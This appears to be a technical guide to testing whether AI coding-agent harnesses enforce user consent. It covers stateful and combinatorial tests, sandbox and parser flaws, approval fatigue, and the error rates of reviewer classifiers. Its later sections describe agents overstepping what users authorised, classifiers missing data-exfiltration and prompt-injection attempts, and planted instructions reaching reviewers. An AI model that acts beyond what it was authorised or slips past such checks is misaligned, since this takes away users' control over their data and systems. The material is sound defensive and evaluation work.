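Hypothesis can restrict when an action is available, for example by offering "revoke" only after an approval. This avoids wasted steps. But if "fetch" had the same restriction, Hypothesis would never generate an unapproved fetch, so the test could not show whether the product blocks one.

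The generated settings should include whether a user is present to answer permission prompts. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Code asks before using a project's MCP servers in an interactive session but loads them without asking in non-interactive runs.

### A failure shrinks from twelve steps to three

Suppose a harness tells its shell proxy about approvals but forgets to tell it about revocations. The generator might find the defect with this sequence:

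1. approve(files.example, 30)
2. start_subagent(main)
3. fetch(main, web tool, docs.example)
4. set_mode(offline)
5. approve(docs.example, 45)
6. wait(10)
7. set_mode(normal)
8. fetch(subagent, shell, docs.example)
9. revoke(files.example)
10. revoke(docs.example)
11. wait(5)
12. fetch(subagent, shell, docs.example)

The test fails at step 12 because the recorder logs a connection to docs.example after the user has revoked the approval. A developer might suspect the subagent, the mode changes or the waiting.

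The library now tries simpler versions. It deletes the steps involving files.example, and the test still fails, so those steps stay out. It replaces the subagent with the main agent in the last step, which also fails, so it no longer needs to start a subagent. When it deletes step 10, the test passes, because the approval is still current, so the revocation has to stay. Changing the last fetch from the shell to the web tool also makes the test pass. Eventually three steps remain:

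1. approve(docs.example, 1)
2. revoke(docs.example)
3. fetch(main, shell, docs.example)

From these steps, the developer knows to look at how the shell route handles revocation. The steps also make a good regression test once the developer has fixed the defect.

Shrinking works on real systems too. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, tested ShardStore, a storage system for Amazon S3, against small reference models. The tool reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 KiB, to 6 operations, with one crash and two writes totalling 2 bytes. Such tools don't guarantee the smallest possible failing sequence, but Bornholt and colleagues found the results good enough without writing custom shrinking rules.

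Shrinking depends on repeatable runs. If a simpler sequence fails only some of the time, it may pass when the library tries it, and the library will then keep a step that isn't needed to cause the failure. The test should therefore control the clock, random numbers and, where possible, the order in which background tasks run.

The pseudocode runs one step at a time, so it can't find the defect in which two simultaneous fetches share a one-time approval. Bornholt and colleagues used separate tools for timing problems. One explores every possible ordering of events in small pieces of code, and another samples orderings at random in larger tests.

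### How many runs are enough

Let *p* be the probability that one generated run triggers a defect. A run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Runs that trigger the defect | Found in 100 runs | Found in 1,000 runs | Found in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
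| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Hypothesis' default of 100 runs would probably miss a defect that one run in 1,000 triggers. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of triggering a defect at least once takes about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the probability that a single run triggers it. If each run of the harness takes a second, the 3,000 runs needed for a one-in-1,000 defect take 50 minutes, and the three million needed for a one-in-a-million defect take about 35 days.

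Here *p* depends on the generator and doesn't measure how often the defect affects users. A developer can therefore raise *p* by generating better cases. In the three-step failure above, the approval, revocation and fetch all have to name the same host. That happens once in a million attempts if each step picks at random from 1,000 hosts, and once in four if each picks from only two.

Bornholt and colleagues made their tests more likely to read keys that an earlier step had written and to use sizes near the limits where bugs are common. They still allowed other values, since a generator that produces only the expected cases builds the developer's assumptions into the test. More elaborate choices, such as copying the distribution of object sizes in production, made no difference. For consent, the equivalent of testing sizes near a limit is fetching just before, exactly when and just after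 an approval expires.

Other defects appear only after a long sequence of events. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code counts permission refusals in each session and, after a set number, falls back to prompting the user. A generator that mixes approvals and refusals evenly may rarely produce enough refusals to reach that number. It should sometimes generate long streaks of refusals, or the test should run with a lower threshold. ShardStore's tests similarly missed a bug in the code that handles data missing from a cache, because every test used a very large cache. The tests found the bug automatically once the developers made the cache smaller.

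Testers can also change earlier inputs slightly instead of generating each one from scratch. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) notes that fuzzing tools, which run a program on many varied inputs, have long done this, while property-based testing has mostly relied on fresh generation. A sequence that reaches a rare state, such as an approval about to expire in a subagent, is a good starting point for more tests. There is little rigorous evidence on which strategy works best, so Mert, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) built a platform called Etna to compare them.

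### Testing Cedar against a formal model

The consent test is a small example of differential testing, which runs the same inputs through two implementations and looks for disagreements. AWS applies the method to Cedar on a much larger scale. *How We Built Cedar* describes a 1,673-line model in the proof language Lean and 15,693 lines of production code in Rust, some of which the model doesn't cover. AWS generates policies, data and requests, gives them to both versions and compares the answers. It tests each target for six hours a day, with millions of inputs for most targets.

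Comparing Cedar's Rust code with its model uncovered 10 bugs, and property-based tests of the Rust code alone found another 11. In one mismatch, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model didn't. Such differences matter for fetch rules, because a check can allow a forbidden address if it parses the address differently from the code that connects to it.

The Cedar team also found that covering every line of code wasn't enough, because a generator could do so even when many of its inputs exercised only error handling. In another generator's policies, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator that builds more varied expressions, which cut the share to 9.7%.

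The paper lists nine bugs that testing missed:

| Reason | Missed bugs |
|---|---|
| The generator never produced the trigger, or was very unlikely to | 3 |
| The tests didn't generate malformed policies or schemas | 3 |
| The tests didn't call the relevant interface | 3 |

One of the first three bugs was in Cedar's `in` operator, which checks whether someone belongs to a group, so it could have affected real permissions. Another was a policy check that never finished on certain inputs. The team found it while trying to prove that the check always terminates, which is a good reason to use proofs as well as tests.

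Reference models also contain bugs. One of Cedar's mismatches occurred because the model rejected a valid form of IPv6 address, and two of the 16 issues that Bornholt and colleagues list were errors in ShardStore's reference models. These errors surfaced because the model and the product disagreed, but the test passes if both contain the same error.

For example, suppose an approval should last an hour, but the harness restarts the hour each time the agent uses the approval. If the developer writes the reference model by reading the harness's code, the model may repeat this mistake. A fetch two hours after the approval would then pass every test. The developer, or preferably someone else, should therefore write the reference model from the written property and reuse none of the harness's code. The model should also give the right verdicts on example traces that a person has already judged.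 A consent model takes only a few dozen lines, so a person can review it line by line.

### How well developers test harnesses now

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the existing tests of ten open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw but not Claude Code or Codex. It focused on harness code that depends on model output, such as the code that reads a tool call and determines how to handle it. On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code. The mutation score, which is the share of artificial faults that make at least one test fail, was 33.60%.

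The gap between those two numbers matters to anyone who relies on coverage. About a quarter of the artificial faults were in code that the tests ran, but no test detected them.

Individual projects varied widely around the averages. RD-Agent's tests caught 3.58% of the faults, while Kimi Code's caught 70.94% and covered 92.83% of the lines that depend on model output. Kimi Code's developers had built scripted models, local servers and simulated environments that new tests can reuse. All ten projects used substitutes for the model, but OpenClaw's were less systematic, which made unusual situations harder to set up.

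Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 conditions that depend on model output and checked whether tests had exercised every outcome of each one:

| Type of condition | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy guards | 15 of 30 | 50.0% |
| Agent orchestration | 14 of 98 | 14.3% |

The two rows come from separate ways of classifying the same 700 conditions, so they can overlap. The researchers suggest that policy guards do better because a test can easily replace the policy with a fake that returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test shows that the harness obeys a denial, but not that the real policy denies the right requests. Orchestration is harder to test because it depends on what several agents have already done. This is worrying for consent because restrictions must carry over from one agent to another.

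To fill these gaps, the team built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests miss. It looks up how the harness's parts exchange data so that its fake tool calls and histories are realistic. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new and developers had confirmed 69. The count includes harness bugs in general, not only permission failures.

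Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, is supposed to remove secrets from its saved history, but it failed to remove those inside nested lists. Its developers fixed this by making the removal work at any depth. A generator that nests values at random would probably have found the bug quickly.

HarnessTester detected only 43 of 250 known bugs from the projects' histories, though the best competing tool detected 2. Another seven apparent detections were false alarms, some of them caused by unrealistic set-ups such as a tool call without a required field. A scripted model should be able to request any action, but most of its calls need to be well formed, or the test will mainly exercise the harness's error messages.

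### Routes that the recording network misses

A test can pass because the recorder missed the fetch. For example, if the developer replaces the harness's web library with the recorder, it captures the web-fetch tool's requests but not those of shell commands or hooks, which make their own connections. A safer test runs the whole product on an isolated machine whose only network connection leads to the recorder. Name lookups should also go to the recorder if the definition of a fetch includes them.

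The second assertion in the pseudocode fails if an approved shell fetch doesn't appear in the record, so the developer learns that either the recorder doesn't cover that route or the route is broken. This check covers only the routes that the generator includes, so the generator should take its list from the inventory of routes. Otherwise the tests can miss bugs in the omitted routes, like the three Cedar bugs in interfaces that nobody had tested.

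Some substitutes remove a route from the test. A scripted model usually replaces the provider's whole service, including any web search that runs on the provider's servers. A harness without its normal display may never load the images in an answer. Those routes need separate tests with the real service or display.

The product may also not expose the information a test needs. Naziri and colleagues found this with cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. It doesn't report whether it has read a line as a job or as a setting, so the coding agent's test had to fill the file with 1,000 settings, the maximum, and check whether one more line caused an error. A harness should record which approval it used for each fetch. Without that record, a test can't tell whether the harness used the right approval or happened to reach the same decision using the wrong one.

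### Checks that read a command differently from the shell

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* argues that the hard part of a permission system is less the rules themselves than reading things correctly, such as a command as the shell will read it. In October 2026, Cornelißen reported on two products that had failed at this:

| Product | Promise that failed | Versions affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
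| Mistral Vibe | Only commands on the approved list run without a prompt | Before 2.25.4 | Update to 2.25.4 or later |
| Roo Code | The same, when automatic approval is on | All, up to 3.54.0 | None, because development has ended |

In both cases, the check identified a harmless command, but the shell also ran something else. Ordinary tests of the approved list could easily pass, because the list was correct and the mistake was in how the product parsed the command.

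A property-based test can also miss this if its reference model uses the product's own command parser to predict what a command will do, because the model then repeats the parser's mistakes. The test should run the command in the real shell, on an isolated machine, and check its effects. For the fetch promise, those are the connections in the recorder's log. For an approved list, the test can compare the programs the check identified with the programs the operating system started.

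The generator should also combine quoting, variables, redirections and nested commands. The generated commands should run in every shell the product supports, because Bash and PowerShell read the same text differently. They should include commands that developers use every day, so that a parser can't pass the tests by rejecting anything complicated.

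## Choosing which configurations to test

A generated test checks the fetch promise only in the configuration it runs in, so a team has to decide which configurations to test. The first, rough count of Codex's core configurations came to 810. If each scripted test takes one second, running one test in each configuration takes 13.5 minutes. Ten optional plugins bring that count to 829,440, and testing them all takes 9.6 days. A fuller count came to 24,480 core configurations. Running one test in each takes only 6.8 hours, so a team can cover all of them overnight and sample only the plugins.

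### Covering every pair of values

The usual way to sample is with a covering array, a set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any *t* settings. Four of Codex's settings, with three values each, have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. These nine rows cover every pair of values (*t* = 2):

| Row | Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Web search | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read-only | untrusted | disabled | macOS |
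| 2 | read-only | on-request | cached | Windows |
| 3 | read-only | never | live | Linux |
| 4 | workspace-write | untrusted | cached | Linux |
| 5 | workspace-write | on-request | live | macOS |
| 6 | workspace-write | never | disabled | Windows |
| 7 | full access | untrusted | live | Windows |
| 8 | full access | on-request | disabled | Linux |
| 9 | full access | never | cached | macOS |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. Each row contains only one pair from those two columns, so an array with fewer than nine rows could not cover them all.

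Any three settings have 27 combinations, and nine rows can cover only nine of them. Suppose the network limit fails only in workspace-write mode, with the "never" policy, on Linux. The array tests workspace-write with "never" only on Windows, so every test passes. Covering all three-way combinations would take 27 rows.

Plugins suit this method well because each is either on or off. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the known formula, by which *N* tests can cover every pair among *k* switches if *k* is at most the binomial coefficient C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉). Six tests can therefore cover every pair among ten plugins, since C(5, 3) = 10, and ten tests are enough for 126 plugins. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows an array of 13 tests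 that covers every three-way combination of ten switches, whereas testing every configuration would take 1,024.

A team can run each of the 810 core configurations with those 13 sets of plugins in just under three hours. These runs reach every defect that depends on at most three plugins, however many core settings it also depends on, provided the test case would trigger it.

That last condition matters because some defects need an unusual sequence of steps. Suppose a defect occurs in only one sandbox mode on one operating system, and one in 1,000 generated sequences triggers it there. A day of machine time allows 86,400 cases. If the team divides them among the nine rows above, the one row with that mode and system gets 9,600. If it divides them among all 810 core configurations, each gets about 107, and the 90 with that mode and system get the same 9,600 in total. Spreading the cases out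 is therefore just as likely to find this defect, and it also reaches defects that need a third setting. A small array is better when each configuration is slow or expensive to set up, such as one that needs a fresh Windows machine.

### How many settings real failures involve

Covering arrays are useful only if most defects depend on a few settings. The main evidence comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which counts how many conditions, including inputs as well as settings, had to be true at once to trigger each recorded failure.

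- **A NASA data system:** The researchers analysed 329 error reports. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two for 93% and three for 98%.
- **Medical devices:** Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of 109 flaws that led to recalls. The most complex needed four conditions.
- **The Mozilla browser and Apache web server:** One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

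Pairwise testing did much worse on some components. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* suggests testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but notes that this can't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is also selective, since the medical figures leave out 233 of the 342 software recalls because their records didn't give enough detail. Failure databases also contain only failures that someone triggered and noticed, so they are likely to miss those that need seven or eight conditions.

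Slides published by NASA (2012) raise the possibility that, as testers and users find the simple faults, the remaining ones take more conditions to trigger. This may be less true of consent failures, because users rarely notice them, so even a simple one could survive for a long time.

The 2004 paper also warns that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Consent depends on such sequences, so testers should use a covering array to choose the settings and the stateful test to generate the approvals, revocations and fetches in each configuration.

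### Testing every configuration of JHipster

Researchers can measure what sampling misses only if they know all the faults. To find them, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, exhaustively tested JHipster, a program that generates web applications. JHipster has 48 options, such as which database to use, and 162,508 valid configurations. The researchers excluded some of these, such as those using Oracle's proprietary database, added a choice about deployment, and tested all 26,256 resulting configurations.

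Building the test system took eight person-months. The tests ran on 80 machines over four nights and used 4,376 hours of computing time, or about ten minutes per configuration. Of the configurations tested, 9,376 (35.7%) failed to compile or build. Six faults accounted for 99.1% of these failures. Five of them each occurred only with a particular combination of two options, and the sixth only with a combination of four.

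With the full results, Halin and colleagues could check how many of the six faults each sampling method would have found:

| Sample | Configurations | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| The JHipster team's own list | 12 | 0 |
| One with the most options on, one with the fewest | 2 | 0.67 on average |
| Random | 12 | 2.70 on average |
| Random | 41 | 4.49 on average |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 126 | 5.28 on average |
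| Every three-way combination | 126 | 6 |

The team's own list did worse than a random sample of the same size, which is a good reason not to rely on a few configurations that seem representative. Random sampling did nearly as well as covering arrays on average, but it can easily miss a rare fault. One fault affected only 128 configurations, or about 0.5%. A random sample of 41 has roughly an 18% chance of including one of them, while the pairwise array is certain to include one because the fault depends on two options. The three-way array found the four-option fault by luck, since it doesn't guarantee covering every combination of four options.

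The study covered one release of one program, and its failures were easy to detect. The generated tests ran about 45% of the Java code on average, and a configuration that built successfully but broke a security guarantee without causing an error would have counted as a pass. The study therefore supports sampling to find faults that stop the product from working, but is weaker evidence for sampling to find faults involving consent. Even the easily detected failures included some false alarms. The researchers traced 242 failures to their own tools and environment, and had to rerun another 2,325 configurations after network errors.

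### Settings that constrain each other

Some combinations are impossible, and removing them can increase the number of tests needed. Suppose a product forbids full access with the "never" policy. That leaves 72 of the 81 combinations and makes row 9 of the array invalid. Deleting row 9 would also remove the only test of "cached" on macOS, along with four other valid pairs. Two new rows can restore them:

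- full access, untrusted, cached, macOS
- read-only, never, cached, macOS

The new array has ten rows, and nine would not be enough. With nine rows, each approval policy would have to appear exactly three times, once with each web-search value. Full access would also appear three times, but only two policies can be combined with it, so one of them would have to appear with it twice. That policy must also appear with the other two sandbox modes, so it would need at least four rows instead of three.

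Such constraints make the smallest array much harder to find. For pairs of on/off settings, Serra and colleagues note that the problem goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They developed the first integer-programming method that solves this case exactly, and a faster heuristic that often finds the smallest array. Most teams don't need the minimum, because a few extra one-second tests add little time, but they do need a generator that accepts constraints and works out their consequences. If plugin A requires B and B requires C, for example, the generator must leave out any test that includes A without C.

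Constraints don't always increase the number of tests needed. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui et al., 2026) gives an example with an operating system, a browser, a network and a database. One rule excludes two of the 36 combinations, and nine tests still cover every valid pair of values.

Settings that have no effect are harder to handle than forbidden ones, because the test still runs normally. If the only row that pairs Codex's network proxy with Linux has the network off, that pair counts as covered even though the proxy never ran. The array should therefore use the three network states from the earlier count instead of two separate switches. Similarly, the reviewer setting needs tests under a policy that produces approval requests.

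### Analysing all configurations together

A software product line is a family of programs built from shared code, with options that determine what each program contains. Researchers have developed ways to check the whole family without running every program separately. Halin and colleagues describe a tool that tested WordPress by running code only once when several configurations shared it. Type-checking methods, which look for certain errors without running the program, have been used on code as large as the Linux kernel.

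A simplified example shows how this could work for consent. Let *N* mean that shell commands have network access, *P* that the proxy is on, *A* that the proxy's rules allow the requested host, and *G* that a current grant covers the request. A sandboxed command can fetch without consent if:

*N* and (not *P* or *A*) and not *G*

A solver would find that this is possible with the network on and the proxy off. If the developer requires the proxy to be on and to allow only requests with a grant, the solver would find no such case. The formula doesn't include the surface or the web-search setting, so the result holds for every value of both.

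The formula describes only one route, and someone has to show that the code matches it. Halin and colleagues decided against these methods for JHipster because its options affected files in several languages and the methods can require heavy changes to the test environment. Agent products have the same problem because their settings affect the harness, the operating system's sandbox, the vendor's servers and third-party plugins. It is more practical to put the consent decision in one small function, analyse that function for all settings, and test whether the rest of the product follows its decisions.

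### When the most permissive case is enough

If a setting can only take permissions away, a product that prevents unapproved fetches with the setting off should also prevent them with it on. Let *U*(*c*) be the set of unapproved fetches possible in configuration *c*. If *c* differs from *d* only by added restrictions, then *U*(*c*) ⊆ *U*(*d*), so if *U*(*d*) is empty, *U*(*c*) must be empty too. With ten switches that only restrict, testing the configuration with all of them off would cover all 1,024 configurations.

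Some settings are designed so that the most restrictive value applies. In Claude Code, a block on an MCP server applies even if other settings allow the server. Anthropic also provides a cap on how much effort a model may use, and if several settings files set one, the lowest applies.

The argument has limits even when the settings work as designed. Full access deliberately lets the agent fetch without asking, so the most permissive case to test is the loosest configuration in which the developer promises that the agent will ask for consent. Operating systems and surfaces can't be ranked from strict to permissive, so they still need separate tests. The companion requirement, that approved fetches work, is hardest to meet in the strictest configuration, because its restrictions may block them.

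The argument fails most easily for allow lists. Removing a domain from a list should reduce the agent's access, so an empty list should be the strictest setting. But software may instead treat an empty list as if nobody had set a limit.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox runtime failed to enforce its network limit properly if the policy listed no allowed domains, so sandboxed code could make requests outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. A tester who checked only the longest list could have seen the sandbox refuse every unlisted host and wrongly concluded that shorter lists were safe too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the defect a low severity score of 1.8, but it is still serious for the consent promise because someone might leave the list empty to block every fetch.

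Products also differ in what they intend an empty list to mean. Blaxel and E2B, which both host sandboxes for running code, are included in this comparison:

| Setting | If left out | If empty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's list of channel plugins, which can push messages into a session | Anthropic's default list applies | Blocks them all |
| Codex's administrator list of web-search modes | No restriction on the mode | Allows only "disabled" |
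| Codex's administrator list of MCP servers | No restriction from this list | Disables them all |
| E2B's list of name servers, when filtering by domain | Allows Google's public name server | Allows none |
| Blaxel's list of allowed domains | Test | Allows every domain that isn't forbidden |

Blaxel's *Proxy domains* documents this choice, but someone who copies an empty list from another product could get the opposite of what they wanted. In E2B, an update that omits the list of name servers resets it, which can change which ones the sandbox may contact.

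Adding an entry to an allow list can also remove access. In Claude Code, once an administrator's list contains an MCP server identified by its address, every remote server must match an address on the list. If the list also contains servers identified by name, deleting the only address can loosen the restriction by letting remote servers match by name again. Anthropic warns that users choose those names, so a name doesn't show which server will run.

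A generated test can check whether adding a restriction ever gives the agent more access. It runs the same scripted steps in two configurations, the second with one extra restriction, and checks that the second run contacts no host that the first didn't. The generated lists of allowed hosts should include a missing list, an empty one, one with a single entry and one with several. Comparing a list containing docs.example with an empty list would expose a failure like the one in the sandbox runtime, as long as the script also tries a host that isn't on either list.

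### Forbidding configurations

An administrator can sometimes rule out a configuration instead of testing it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which are starting values. For example, the requirement `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]` rules out full access. If a user's settings specify full access, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. A managed default of workspace-write wouldn't rule out full access, because a user could select it during the session.

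Administrators should check which settings a requirement leaves available, because one that permits only cached web search also leaves "disabled" available. The earlier estimate that OpenAI's own restrictions would cut 1,800 Codex configurations to 360 included only the cached setting, so the correct figure is 720.

Codex also leaves a setting unrestricted if the requirements don't mention it. If a user belongs to several groups with different requirements, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules. A rule that limits sandbox modes could therefore apply in place of another group's rule that limits approval policies. The test plan needs users who belong to several groups as well as users who belong to only one.

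A restriction can fail to load. As OpenAI described it in June 2026, Codex first looks for a valid local copy of the requirements set on OpenAI's servers. If there isn't one and the download fails, it continues without those requirements. A new laptop with a poor connection could then run in a configuration the administrator thought was impossible. Codex can also read requirements from a file on the machine, so the most important limits are safer there.

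Tests of a ban should try to select the forbidden value everywhere a user can set it, including the command line. They should also cover a first launch without access to the requirements server. These tests take much less work than testing every configuration that the ban removes. If any test fails, those configurations have to go back into the plan.

Claude Code has a similar control for MCP servers. If an administrator installs a `managed-mcp.json` file, users can't add their own servers. Anthropic suggests checking this by trying to add a made-up server, which Claude Code should refuse before contacting any address. Some other servers can still load, including those the Claude desktop app supplies to its own sessions, so the inventory needs separate entries for them.

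### Choosing a method

A team can combine these methods by going through its settings in the following order:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody needs the configuration, and an administrator can forbid it | Forbid it and test the ban |
| The setting can't affect the enforcement point or open a way around it | Don't test its combinations, but vary it at random in other tests |
| The setting can only restrict, and tests support this | Test the loosest case for consent and the strictest for approved fetches |
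| The remaining configurations fit into the available time | Test them all |
| There are too many, and the settings mainly change features | Cover every pair |
| There are too many, and the settings help decide whether a fetch goes ahead | Cover combinations of three to six settings |
| A configuration is common, recently changed or similar to one that failed before | Add extra test cases for it |

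Risk-weighted testing, in the last row, should supplement the coverage of pairs or larger combinations, because a team that tests only the configurations it is worried about will repeat the JHipster developers' mistake. Even an unusual configuration with few users deserves extra tests if a failure there would expose especially sensitive data.

Suppose a company uses Codex with ten optional plugins. It forbids full access and both live and indexed search, and it allows either reviewer but only the on-request approval policy. The core then has 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 configurations: four sandbox and network states, two reviewers, two search settings, three systems, three surfaces, and two agent types (main agent and subagent). Running each configuration with the 13 sets of plugins takes 3,744 tests, or a little over an hour. In an eight-hour night, there is time to run seven generated cases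 for each combination.

Teams that already have a list of test configurations can measure its coverage, the share of value combinations it includes, before replacing it. For the four settings in the nine-row array, testing one familiar configuration on all three operating systems covers only 12 of the 54 pairs, or 22%. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that a set's coverage is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring coverage of larger combinations too, because nobody has shown that the product works for the untested ones. The nine-row array covers all the pairs but only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations, and the team should record both figures with its results.

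## Measuring consent decisions made by people and models

Tests can show that the harness never fetches without a recorded approval, but not that the approval was sensible. If one user reads a prompt carefully and another clicks "yes" without looking, the harness records the same event for both, such as a grant for docs.example from the user at 10:00. Evaluating these decisions therefore means measuring error rates, for people as well as for reviewer models.

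### How carefully people decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure shows that users were inattentive, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, nearly the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan just because it is poor.

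A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) The auto-mode classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
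| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. A person checking everything the classifier allowed would have caught only 6 of the remaining 116.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own projects. That setting less easily explains the decline during sessions, from refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved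 at least one kind of action without looking closely.

Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script shows a short, ordinary command, but the consequences depend on the script's contents. A prompt for a fetch should therefore state the destination, the data the request will send and how long the approval lasts.

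Asking for approval less often also helps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a hypothetical guard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times, and argues that the second can produce a worse outcome because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the malicious request arrives. Some people cope with frequent requests by approving automatically and interrupting when something looks wrong, which experienced Claude Code users do more than new ones. Interrupting can rescue a long task, but a fetch finishes in a second, too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

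### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model that answers most prompts in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a proposed action goes through these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules. Deny and ask rules still work, but it suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. It approves most read-only actions and edits in the working directory without review.
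3. It sends nearly everything else, including web fetches and most shell commands, to a classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

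Claude Code withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so text on a web page can't reach it directly and the agent can't argue for its own actions. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers now do the review, and Anthropic describes what the classifier receives only for requests that Claude Code sends itself.

Some blocks are absolute, such as the built-in rule against sending sensitive data to outsiders. The user can lift others by naming the exact action. For example, a user can authorise Claude to overwrite a branch's history by asking it to force-push that branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

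Codex's Auto-review covers less. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews actions that the sandbox already allows.
2. When the agent needs to cross the boundary, for example to make a blocked network request, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent.
3. The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It can also run read-only checks.
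4. If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn.

The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

Codex's reviewer can check whether an address came from the project's documentation, but instructions planted in that documentation may also reach it. Claude Code's classifier is shielded from planted text, but if the user never mentioned an address, it can't distinguish one the agent found from one the agent made up.

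A team can use an ordinary test to check what happens when a reviewer, whether a person or a model, gives no answer. Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict. The team can disconnect the reviewer and confirm that no unapproved action goes through.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published its main figures when it introduced auto mode. OpenAI's come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

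| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 staff tool calls | 0.9% of requests that staff had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The columns can't be used to rank the companies, because the companies used different cases and OpenAI's first figure counts only requests to leave the sandbox. It also counts staff approvals as correct, so some of the 0.9% may be mistaken approvals that the reviewer correctly caught.

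An action is overeager when the agent, while trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic collected its 52 examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The sample is also small. If the 17% miss rate reflects nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

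In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but classified the user as having consented, which is the worst kind of error for a promise about consent. It treated a message such as "clean up the PR" as covering a step the user never named.

A low rate of false blocks can still mean that most blocks are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. At Anthropic's rates, auto mode would stop about eight of them, miss two, and block 40 harmless actions. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start overriding them by habit, which is another form of approval fatigue.

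Results are much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so these rates don't contradict the 17%, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the tasks. The classifier has also changed since the study.

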